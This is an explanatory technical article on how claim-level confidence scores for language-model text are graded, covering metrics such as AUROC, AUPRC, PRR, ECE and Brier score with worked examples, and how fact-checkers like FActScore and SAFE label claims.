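# Correctness labels and benchmarks for claim-level uncertainty in long-form text

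## Claims, confidence scores and how the scores are graded

Claim-level uncertainty quantification estimates how likely it is that each factual statement in a large language model's text is true. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text one word or word fragment at a time. Its longer answers often mix accurate statements with invented ones that read just as smoothly. A claim-level method gives each statement a numerical score, so that a reader or another program can check, flag or delete those with the lowest scores. Comparing these methods requires a test set in which the statements are already labeled as correct or incorrect.

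### One biography, six claims

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) includes a short biography of Madonna written by a language model. The biography gives her date and place of birth and credits her with record sales of over 300 million, 20 Grammy Awards, a Golden Globe and an Emmy. The number of awards is wrong. The table below splits part of the text into six claims. The confidence scores are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the labels assume that a checker rejected the Grammy count and the Emmy.

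| Claim | Confidence score | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| Madonna is an American singer. | 0.9 | correct |
| Madonna's date of birth is August 16, 1958. | 0.8 | correct |
| Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards. | 0.7 | incorrect |
| Madonna's birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. | 0.6 | correct |
| Madonna has won a Golden Globe Award. | 0.4 | correct |
| Madonna has won an Emmy Award. | 0.3 | incorrect |

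A claim is a short factual statement, taken from a longer answer, that a checker can judge on its own. The confidence score is the number an uncertainty method gives the claim, and a higher score means the claim is more likely to be correct. (Many papers report uncertainty instead, where a higher number means the opposite.) The correctness label is the verdict researchers grade the score against. In most benchmarks it comes from an automatic fact-checker that searches Wikipedia or the web. The base rate is the share of claims in a test set labelled "incorrect". Here it is two in six, or 33%. In the test sets of Fadeeva and colleagues it ranged from 6% to 29%, depending on the model and language.

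Confidence scores come from several families of methods:

- Token-probability methods combine the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the claim as it wrote them, for instance by multiplying them together.
- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, takes at each word the probability of all alternatives that keep the claim's meaning and divides it by the probability of all alternatives that either keep or contradict that meaning, so that doubt about wording, or about which kind of fact to state next, drops out.
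- Claim-response entailment, as Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, define it, samples further answers to the same prompt and averages how strongly each of them implies the claim, according to a separate classifier.
- Graph centrality methods gather the claims from all the sampled answers, link each claim to every answer that implies it, and score a claim by how central its place in the resulting network is.
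- Question-based consistency turns the claim into a question, puts that question to the model several times and measures how far the replies agree.
- Stated confidence is what the model replies when someone asks it how sure it is that the claim is true.

Token probability and CCP need the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. OpenAI's interface limited Fadeeva and colleagues to five alternative tokens per position, while they used ten for other models. Methods that compare sampled answers need only the text of those answers.

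### Why one verdict per answer is not enough

Suppose the checker had judged the Madonna biography as a whole. Because it contains errors, the strict verdict would be "incorrect", and all six scores would be graded against that one label. The grading could not then show whether the claim scored 0.9 deserved more confidence than the claim scored 0.3. Almost every long answer would also be labelled incorrect. Bouchard and colleagues found that 72% of the claims in biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct, and the answers in their study contained about 25 claims on average. If errors were independent, a biography of that length would be error-free about three times in ten thousand.

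A milder kind of whole-answer grading compares the average confidence of an answer with the share of its claims that are correct. Bouchard and colleagues also do this, as a separate test. It can distinguish a reliable biography from an unreliable one, but it doesn't take into account which claims have the low scores. If the first and last claims in the table swapped scores, so that the Emmy claim got 0.9 and "American singer" got 0.3, the average would stay the same.

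Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, call this problem information entanglement. They sampled several one-sentence answers from a model to the question of who founded Apple, and scored each piece of information separately. The names of the three founders had an uncertainty of 0.004, the founding year 0.175, and the statement that Ronald Wayne sold his stake 7.965. A single score for a sentence containing all three would not accurately describe any of them. Wayne did sell his stake, so high uncertainty does not prove error, which is why the scores need grading. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, draw the same conclusion for long answers in general, and add that most existing uncertainty methods need some adaptation before they apply to single claims.

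### AUROC

The most common grade is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Behind the name is a simple quantity: the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines it as a count over all such pairs. With half a point for ties, the count is

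AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of correct claims × number of incorrect claims).

The Madonna table has four correct claims and two incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim. The correct claims at 0.9 and 0.8 rank above both incorrect ones, so four pairs are in the right order. The correct claims at 0.6 and 0.4 rank above the Emmy claim at 0.3 but below the Grammy count at 0.7, which adds two more. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value under 0.5 means the method tends to rank errors above correct claims.

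AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It also does not depend directly on the base rate. Replacing each correct claim in the table with ten identical copies would put 60 of 80 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC would still be 0.75.

### AUPRC and the base rate

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a confidence score finds the members of one class, which the researcher chooses. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, choose the unsupported claims, as Fadeeva and colleagues had done. The researcher then flags claims in order of confidence, starting with the lowest. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, recall is the share of all unsupported claims flagged so far, and AUPRC summarises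 precision over the whole range of recall.

In the table, the first claim flagged is the Emmy, which is an error, so precision is 1. The second error, the Grammy count, is the fourth claim flagged, after two correct claims, so precision there is 0.5. The AUPRC is the average of the two, 0.75, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence. If there were ten copies of each correct claim, 20 correct claims would be flagged before the Grammy count. Precision at that point would drop to 2 in 22 and the AUPRC to 0.55, although the method would order pairs exactly as well as before.

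AUPRC thus rewards a method when the items it ranks as most suspect are mostly errors, which makes it a sensible metric when errors are rare. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it because usually only a few words in a response are wrong.

A random scorer's AUPRC depends on the share of errors in the test set, called the base rate. The scorer flags a random sample of the claims, so at any threshold the expected share of errors among the flagged claims equals the base rate. Its precision-recall curve is a flat line at that height, and on a large test set its AUPRC equals the base rate. If the correct claims are the class to find, its AUPRC equals one minus the base rate. Bouchard and colleagues found that 79% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were correct. On that set a random scorer would reach an AUPRC of 0.79 at finding correct claims,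 more than twice the best value of 0.34 that Fadeeva and colleagues obtained for finding incorrect ones.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests nine ways of detecting errors in what AI models write about medical images. For the model MedGemma-4B, whose answers were wrong 76.5% of the time, a detector named RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.37, clearly worse than guessing. Its AUPRC was 0.73, while guessing would have scored about 0.77. For another model, Lingshu-32B, with 44.1% of answers wrong, RadFlag's AUROC was better, at 0.45, but its AUPRC was only 0.39. AUPRC values are comparable between methods tested on the same claims with the same labels, but not between different test sets or different models' answers.

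### Prediction-rejection ratio

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much a text improves when one throws away its least confident parts. Start with all the claims, discard them one at a time from the lowest confidence up, and after each step record the share of the remaining claims that are correct. The area under this curve goes into a ratio, which Vashurin and colleagues write as

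PRR = (area for the method − area for random discarding) ÷ (area for perfect discarding − area for random discarding).

Zero is what random discarding achieves, 1 is the best possible, and a negative value is worse than random.

For the Madonna table, the share of correct claims starts at 0.67. Discarding the Emmy claim raises it to 0.80, discarding two correct claims lowers it to 0.75 and then 0.67, and discarding the Grammy count raises it to 1. A perfect ordering would have discarded both errors first. Averaging the points on each curve gives a PRR of about 0.60.

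PRR's advantage over AUROC is that it accepts graded quality, such as a translation that is 80% right. Vashurin and colleagues use PRR for tasks with graded quality, and AUROC and AUPRC for claims. PRR adds little when labels are only correct or incorrect. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found PRR and AUROC almost perfectly correlated and kept AUROC. Bakman and colleagues still report PRR for claims.

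### Calibration: expected calibration error and Brier score

A user who sees "0.7" next to a claim may reasonably take it to mean that about seven in ten such claims are correct. Scores that bear this out are well calibrated, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far they fall short. It sorts claims into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of claims that are correct:

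ECE = sum over bins of (share of all claims in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A lower ECE is better. If the six claims in the Madonna table are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.75 and three of its four claims are correct, so it has no gap. The lower bin has an average confidence of 0.35 and one of its two claims is correct, so its gap is 0.15. That bin holds a third of the claims, so the ECE is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05. With five bins of equal width, the same claims give an ECE of 0.22. The choice of bins matters less on real test sets, which have thousands of claims, but it always affects ECE to some degree.

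ECE also doesn't measure how well the scores rank claims. Bouchard and colleagues tested PageRank, a graph centrality score that Google's founders devised for web pages. It ranked claims better than any other method for Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on science and geography topics, with an AUROC of 0.67, yet its ECE was consistently above 0.6. PageRank divides a total of one among all the points in the network, so each claim gets a small score, however well supported it is.

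Researchers can fix this by using labelled examples to map raw scores onto the range from 0 to 1. Amit and colleagues got the lowest ECE by replacing each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, but this made the ranking worse. Vashurin and colleagues note that such binning can reorder the items, and propose fitting a steadily rising curve instead, which preserves the order. A published ECE therefore depends partly on the mapping used.

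The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, so lower is better. The Grammy count, at 0.7, contributes 0.49, and the first claim, at 0.9, contributes 0.01. The average over all six claims is 0.19. Confident mistakes raise the Brier score sharply. It needs no bins, and it reflects both calibration and how well the confidence scores separate correct from incorrect claims. A method that gives every claim 0.67, the overall share of correct claims, is calibrated on these claims but does not separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

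| Metric | Scores from the Madonna table | Every claim scored 0.67 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 | higher |
| AUPRC (finding incorrect claims) | 0.75 | 0.33 | higher |
| PRR | 0.60 | 0 | higher |
| ECE (two bins) | 0.05 | 0.00 | lower |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.22 | lower |

ECE alone ranks the lazy method higher, even though that method is useless for finding errors. The Brier score ranks the methods correctly here, but like AUPRC, it is hard to compare across test sets because it depends on the share of claims that are incorrect. If only 5% are incorrect, giving every claim a score of 0.95 earns a Brier score below 0.05 without separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

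### Ranking across all answers and within one answer

Pooled AUROC compares every correct claim with every incorrect claim across all answers in the test set. Within-answer AUROC compares only claims from the same answer, then averages over answers, and can give a very different value.

A method can have a high pooled AUROC even if its scores don't distinguish correct claims from wrong ones within any answer. Suppose a method scores two biographies with ten claims each. One is of a famous person and has nine correct claims, all ten of which get a confidence of 1. The other is of an obscure person and has one correct claim, and all ten claims get a confidence of 0. Every claim in a biography has the same score, so the within-answer AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The pooled AUROC is 0.9 because the scores separate the person the model knows more about from the one it knows less about.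 These numbers come from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies several responses to one question instead of several claims in one answer, but the arithmetic is identical.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) puts the relationship into a formula, again for repeated attempts at one problem:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC,

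where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both members come from the same group. In the two biographies, 18 of the 100 pairs do. In a realistic test set λ is tiny. With 500 biographies of similar length and accuracy, which is the number of biography prompts that Bouchard and colleagues used, about one pair in 500 comes from a single answer. The pooled figure then consists almost entirely of comparisons between a claim about one person and a claim about another.

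*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods when a test set has mixed difficulty. Suppose a second method scores the famous person's claims at 0.4 if correct and 0.3 if incorrect, and the obscure person's at 0.9 if correct and 0.8 if incorrect. It ranks the claims perfectly within each biography, so its within-answer AUROC is 1. But its pooled AUROC is 0.19, far below that of the method that could not distinguish between claims in the same biography.

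The right figure depends on how the scores will be used. A program that deletes every claim below a fixed threshold needs scores that are comparable across answers, so pooled AUROC is the fair test. Highlighting doubtful sentences in a single answer requires scores that rank claims well within that answer. But the within-answer figure is undefined for answers whose claims are all correct or all incorrect, and for an answer with a single error, it depends entirely on where that claim ranks.

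The limited evidence suggests that the gap is real. Zhou and colleagues tested five models and four measures of certainty, all based on token probabilities. In every combination, certainty distinguished questions the model could handle from those it could not better than it distinguished right from wrong responses to the same question. Amit and colleagues measured AUROC within single long answers to tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a computer can calculate each entry exactly. For many models, it was between 0.45 and 0.7. Neither study is about biographies, so the size of the gap may be different for factual claims. But a pooled AUROC alone doesn't show that a method can find the error in a given answer.

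The terms "macro-AUROC" and "micro-AUROC" are easy to confuse when comparing these papers. Amit and colleagues call the pooled figure "macro-AUROC" and the within-answer figure "micro-AUROC", which reverses the usual convention in machine learning. In the documentation for scikit-learn's widely used `sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score` function, "micro" means one global calculation and "macro" means the unweighted mean of separate ones. Amit and colleagues say they take their usage from Wang and colleagues, who report a macro AUROC of 0.871 and a micro AUROC of 0.795 for their method on long answers from an online forum but do not say which is which. Wang and colleagues' method therefore ranks better within answers than across them if they follow scikit-learn's convention, but better across answers than within them if Amit and colleagues read them correctly.

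## How retrieval-based fact-checkers label a claim

An automatic fact-checker splits an answer into claims, looks up text relevant to each claim, and uses a language model to check whether the text supports it. Most of these programs are based on either FActScore, which takes its evidence from Wikipedia, or SAFE, which searches the web with Google.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, set out to measure how accurate model-written biographies are. They first hired people to do the checking. This cost about $4 per biography, because a biography contained between 26 and 41 separate facts on average, depending on the model that wrote it, and the annotators had to look up every one. The automatic version gives the same work to language models:

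1. The program cuts the biography into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, along with worked examples of how to break a sentence down. InstructGPT returns a list of "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. In one of the worked examples, a sentence about an actor's first film becomes six facts, among them that *The Moon is the Sun's Dream* is a film and that it came out in 1992.
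2. The program opens the person's page in a copy of English Wikipedia from April 1, 2023, and divides it into passages of up to 256 tokens. A retrieval model selects the five passages closest in meaning to the person's name plus the fact.
3. A second language model, such as ChatGPT, receives the five passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". The program records "True" as supported and "False" as not supported.
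4. The program divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

Min and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the third step. LLaMA, a model from Meta, answers the true-or-false question, and a separate model hides each token of the fact and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that token is. The fact counts as supported only if LLaMA answers "True" and the average likelihood is high enough. The second test helps because LLaMA sometimes ignored the passages. For example, it answered "True" to the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. A verdict can therefore depend on the judging model's prior associations as well as the retrieved evidence.

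The fourth step gives the factual precision of an answer *y* against a knowledge source *C*:

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) ÷ (number of atomic facts in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answered, so refusals don't count. In the Madonna table, four of six claims are correct, so f(y) is 0.67, which is one minus the base rate. Over a whole test set, FActScore can differ from one minus the base rate because it gives every answer the same weight, regardless of length. If one biography has 10 facts, all supported, and another has 40, half of them supported, the FActScore is 0.75, but only 60% of all the facts are supported. Researchers who grade confidence scores need only the individual verdicts from the third step.

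### What "supported" means

FActScore is based on the idea that a fact-checker should judge a statement against a particular source that its users trust. Min and colleagues therefore check whether Wikipedia supports a statement, without deciding whether it is true. The label "not supported" can mean either that Wikipedia contradicts the statement or that it doesn't mention it.

Min and colleagues checked how often claims labeled "not supported" are actually true by searching the whole web for 30 such claims that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. They found support for three. One was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. A benchmark that treats "not supported" as "incorrect" would lower a method's score for giving the memoir claim high confidence, even though the claim is true.

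The definition also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions fairly well, but there are exceptions. The title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page includes the word "inventor", although he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. Wikipedia also gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year in which the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See, so a claim with either date is supported in one place and contradicted in another.

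### SAFE

SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends the approach to subjects other than biography. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It also begins by splitting the answer into individual facts. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count the operations that follow for each fact:

1. A language model rewrites the fact so that it makes sense on its own. "He won it in 1921", for instance, would become "Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921".
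2. The model decides whether the fact is relevant to the question. If not, SAFE labels it "irrelevant" and stops.
3. The model writes a search query, and SAFE sends it to Google. This happens up to five times.
4. The model reasons about the search results and gives its verdict, "supported" or "not supported".

SAFE can thus make eight calls to a language model and five to Google to check one relevant fact. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAFE also has the model write out its reasoning at every stage, which adds time and cost.

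SAFE uses the snippets that a search engine shows under each link as evidence, without opening the pages themselves. Wan and colleagues found that these snippets average about 24 words. FActScore uses up to 1,280 tokens of text for each fact, though all from the same page.

### One claim in both systems

One claim that Min and colleagues discuss shows how the two systems could disagree. Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search, wrote that Zamfir Arbore was part of the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia's page on *Românul* confirms this, but its page on Arbore does not mention it. A human annotator labelled the claim "not supported", which Min and colleagues count as a mistake because the annotators had instructions to search all of Wikipedia.

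Automatic FActScore can make the same mistake. It searches only the page on Arbore, so none of the five passages it retrieves can contain the sentence about the newspaper's staff. If the judging model relies only on those passages, it labels the claim "not supported".

If the sentence used "he", SAFE would first replace the pronoun with "Zamfir Arbore", and would presumably accept the claim as relevant to his biography. It might then search for "Zamfir Arbore Românul staff". If one of the snippets comes from the newspaper's page and includes his name, SAFE labels the claim "supported". If the snippet breaks off before his name, SAFE has four more searches, but may still label the claim "not supported". A benchmark's label for the claim could therefore depend on which checker its makers chose, or even on where Google cut off a sentence.

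SAFE and automatic FActScore can also disagree about facts that are irrelevant to the question. When asked for a biography of John Estes, Perplexity AI described William Estes, an American actor. The human annotators labelled these facts irrelevant, and SAFE's relevance check should remove them too. Automatic FActScore has no label for irrelevant facts, so it would compare them with the page on John Estes and probably reject them, although they are true of William Estes. SAFE's relevance check can also remove facts it should keep. Wan and colleagues found that it had discarded a definition of a priori knowledge from an answer comparing a priori with a posteriori knowledge.

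SAFE may also accept a false claim if its web search finds a site that repeats the error, while FActScore would reject the claim for lack of support in Wikipedia. But FActScore's copy of Wikipedia ends in April 2023, so it cannot support claims about later events.

The choice of source affects how many claims are labeled. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five versions given extra training meant to improve their accuracy. They checked the claims in the models' biographies against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Switching to Wikipedia lowered measured precision by about 20 percentage points for the versions that wrote full-length biographies, and it changed their ranking.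 The comparison doesn't show which source was right more often, since Wikipedia may omit true facts and the web may repeat false ones.

### What later systems changed

The original FActScore depends on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, closed commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect, and on the original LLaMA weights, which have become hard to get. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rewrites the code to accept any model from Hugging Face, a public repository. Lage and Ostermann tested four models and chose Gemma to judge the claims because its overall scores came closest to those of the human annotators. They chose Olmo to split the text into claims. It did almost as well as Gemma, and its developers have published its training data.

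Lage and Ostermann then ran this combination on existing biographies by ten models. The scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with the original ones and ranked the models in the same order as when ChatGPT gave the verdicts. But the scores were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50%, compared with 73% when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% with LLaMA's stricter test. Depending on the version of the checker, 27% to 50% of the facts in an average GPT-4 biography would count as unsupported.

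This is good enough for ranking language models, but not for grading confidence scores. AUPRC and the Brier score depend on the base rate, so they would change with the checker even if the confidence scores stayed the same. A correlation between ten model averages also does not show whether two checkers reject the same claims.

FaStfact, the system of Wan and colleagues, differs from SAFE in both the computation it needs and the evidence it uses. It gives the language model a longer piece of the answer at a time, up to the whole text, and asks it to extract claims that make sense on their own. This removes SAFE's separate calls for rewriting and relevance. In the same step, the model judges each claim from its own knowledge, choosing one of six labels, including "supported", "likely supported", "unsure", "non-supported" and "irrelevant". FaStfact accepts this judgment without any search if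 the label is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

FaStfact searches the web for the remaining claims and downloads the pages it finds instead of relying on snippets. The average page has about 7,054 words, roughly 300 times as many as a snippet. A keyword search then picks out the parts most relevant to the claim, so the model doesn't have to read the whole page. In the Arbore example, if the search returned the newspaper's page, FaStfact could find the sentence about the staff of *Românul* anywhere on it. Despite the longer evidence, FaStfact used an average of 5,615 tokens per answer, while SAFE used 49,622 with the same language model.

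Letting the checker rely on its own knowledge is riskier when the labels are used to grade confidence scores. Suppose the checker and the model that wrote the answer have learned the same popular misconception. The checker confidently labels the claim correct without searching for evidence that might have revealed the error, and an uncertainty method gets credit for giving a false claim a high score.

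FaStfact also gives more detailed verdicts after a search: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, or unverifiable. It drops unverifiable claims, but its final score counts refuted claims and those with conflicting or insufficient evidence as not supported. *DeepFact* (2026) similarly merges "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" when it compares several checkers, because some of them don't separate the two. The final labels often don't distinguish false claims from those that lack evidence, even when an earlier step did.

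Newer systems are mostly designed to use fewer steps. VeriFastScore is a faster form of VeriScore, a 2024 checker that extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore trains a small Llama model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, using evidence that a separate search has already collected.

Zheng and colleagues' system, EAVer, also uses a single trained model, but the model decides when to search. It groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about the whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found and uses the note to judge every claim in the group. EAVer needed about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE.

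EAVer's final verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it had rated high-confidence and 80% of those it had rated low, but only 67% of those in between, so its confidence is not a simple guide to when a search is necessary. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims about half-familiar subjects lead to vague searches. For example, a search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which a model can easily confuse.

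### The procedure in uncertainty studies

Recent studies of uncertainty methods often use a simpler procedure than any of these. They choose one Wikipedia article for each prompt in advance and use one language model to compare every claim with that article.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) uses 50 biography prompts and 50 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions on many subjects that Wei and colleagues published with SAFE. It includes only LongFact prompts whose subject has its own Wikipedia article, such as the Watts riots or the Kepler space telescope. A program splits the article into passages, finds those most similar to the claim, and gives them to GPT-4o, which labels the claim "correct" or "incorrect". The retrieval step is similar to FActScore's and uses a retrieval model from the same family. Fan and colleagues chose Wikipedia retrieval over SAFE's web search because they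 wanted consistent and reproducible labels.

Bouchard and colleagues first remove claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies as subjective, since those cannot be checked against an encyclopedia. They then use the model to compare each remaining claim with the text of the relevant Wikipedia article. They describe this as the FActScore grading protocol, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is much newer than the models Min and colleagues used, and FActScore's automatic version does not remove subjective claims. Two papers that report "FActScore labels" may therefore differ in both the judge model and the set of claims it labeled.

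The simple procedure keeps FActScore's premise but labels a claim "incorrect" instead of "not supported by this article", which suggests that the claim is false. The Arbore claim would probably be labelled "incorrect" because the article on Arbore does not mention the newspaper. The prompt that Fan and colleagues give to GPT-4o also allows the reply "not enough information", which would be right here. But their final labels are only "correct" and "incorrect", so claims that get this reply must be put in one of the two classes or removed from the test set. Counting them as incorrect raises the base rate of incorrect claims. If they are removed, the test set loses claims about obscure details, which may well be the hardest for uncertainty methods.

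In both studies, the judge is also one of the models being tested. GPT-4o labels claims from its own answers in Fan and colleagues' experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does the same in Bouchard and colleagues'. Each judge is given the Wikipedia text, so it does not have to rely on memory. But the Samuel Oboh case shows that a judge's memory can influence its labels even when the passages contradict it, and when a model judges its own answers, its memory is especially likely to contain the errors that led to its false claims.

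### Cost, reproducibility and live search

The table compares four of the procedures. The counts are for one claim and leave out the splitting of the answer.

| | FActScore | SAFE | FaStfact | One article and one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | Google snippets | The model's own knowledge, or passages from whole web pages | The subject's Wikipedia article, or passages from it |
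| Language model calls | 1 | Up to 8 | 0 if the first judgment is confident, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Web searches | 0 | Up to 5 | 0 if the first judgment is confident, otherwise at least 1 | 0 |
| Same evidence available later | Yes, from the dated copy | No | No | Only if the researchers save the article |

The simple procedure avoids paying for searches, but it can still use many tokens because the judge has to reread the passages for every claim. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, labelling took almost 100,000 tokens per prompt, while writing the five sampled answers took about 1,300. Labelling each answer therefore took around 20,000 tokens, less than half of what SAFE used in Wan and colleagues' tests. But the answers in those tests were more than twice as long, so the number of tokens per word was about the same. Labelling is necessary only for research, not for using an uncertainty method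 in practice.

Live search makes labels harder to reproduce because search results change over time. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer on a fixed local collection of documents and used Google only for the tests. Wikipedia articles are more stable, but editors can change them at any time. FActScore avoids this problem by using a dated copy of Wikipedia, though the copy becomes out of date.

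Labels can still change when the evidence is fixed. Companies may change or withdraw the commercial models they host, and even the way an answer is split into claims varies from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Researchers comparing a new uncertainty method with older ones can avoid these differences by reusing a published set of answers, claims and labels. If they rerun the checker, the claims and verdicts may both change, and a difference in AUROC could come from either the new method or the new labels.

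## Which statements are scored: splitting answers and handling unverifiable claims

Researchers determine which statements a confidence score is tested on when they choose how to split each answer into claims and what to do with claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Either choice can change a method's AUROC. The treatment of these unverifiable claims can even reverse the ranking of two methods when every verdict is correct.

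### How finely to split an answer

An atomic fact should contain one piece of information, but it is often unclear what counts as one piece. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could remain one claim or be split into three, about the medal, the event and the year. Published splitting methods differ widely. The paper cites a comparison in which one method averaged 20.2 claims per biography and another averaged 32.9.

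According to *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), a model's FActScore depends on the splitting method, and the method that gives the highest score is not necessarily the best at splitting. The paper recommends deleting any claim that the original text does not support, since the splitting model may have introduced the error. Splitting can also leave information out. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for this by joining the claims back together and using an entailment classifier to estimate how likely they are to support the whole original text.

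Current models make few outright mistakes when they split answers into claims. Bouchard and colleagues manually checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer and three facts that the model had left out.

Even a faithful split can count the same error several times. The splitting prompt that Bouchard and colleagues use includes an example in which one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of them are nested: that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A wrong year makes one claim incorrect, a wrong mission two, and a wrong role three. The base rate of incorrect claims for this sentence would therefore be 13%, 25% or 38%, though the model made a single mistake each time.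 Keeping only the longest of the nested claims would leave six claims and a base rate of 17% in every case.

Other splits add claims that are almost impossible to get wrong. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. From another, it extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

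The Madonna table shows how this changes AUROC even when the original six claims keep the same scores. Their AUROC was 0.75. Suppose the program also extracts four trivial claims, such as "Madonna is a person", and the method gives each a score of 0.95. All four rank above both errors, so 14 of 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC rises to 0.88. The base rate falls from 33% to 20%. Now suppose the program instead turns the Grammy count into three overlapping claims, each with a score of 0.7 and the label "incorrect". The AUROC drops to 0.63 and the base rate rises to 50%.

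Using whole sentences avoids most of this repetition, but one wrong detail then makes the entire sentence incorrect. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct but only 46% of the sentences. (The two sets do not match exactly, because the researchers removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.)

The size of a claim can also favour one family of methods over another. Question-based consistency can work poorly when claims are very short. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor", for which a natural question is what her profession was. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different correct answers, and the claim then gets a low score. The full sentence lists all five professions and leads to a question with one complete answer.

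Outside biographies, some claims cannot be split into smaller ones. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. Claims from GPT-4's answers to questions from ELI5, a forum for simple explanations, averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for the biography claims of Min and colleagues. Song and colleagues expect long claims like these to be labeled inconclusive more often.

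### Making claims stand alone

A short claim may have lost the context a checker needs. Song and colleagues report that FActScore's method extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. FActScore can partly handle this because it searches only Flaherty's page, but a web search for the same sentence could not establish whose credits they are.

Replacing the pronoun with a name does not always identify the person. Gunjal and Durrett's example about the 1986 medal comes from a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If the claim is only that "Ann Jansson" won a medal, a page about someone else with that name may appear to support it, and the checker labels a false claim correct. The claim needs enough detail to identify the footballer. But if it also includes her date of birth and her club, the checker has to confirm those details too, and many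 pages about her will not include them.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim that strikes the right balance a "molecular fact". It has to meet two criteria:

- Decontextuality: read on its own, the claim is true under exactly the same conditions as it was in the original answer.
- Minimality: among all the rewrites *m* that meet the first criterion, it is the one with the largest |E(m)|, where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support *m*.

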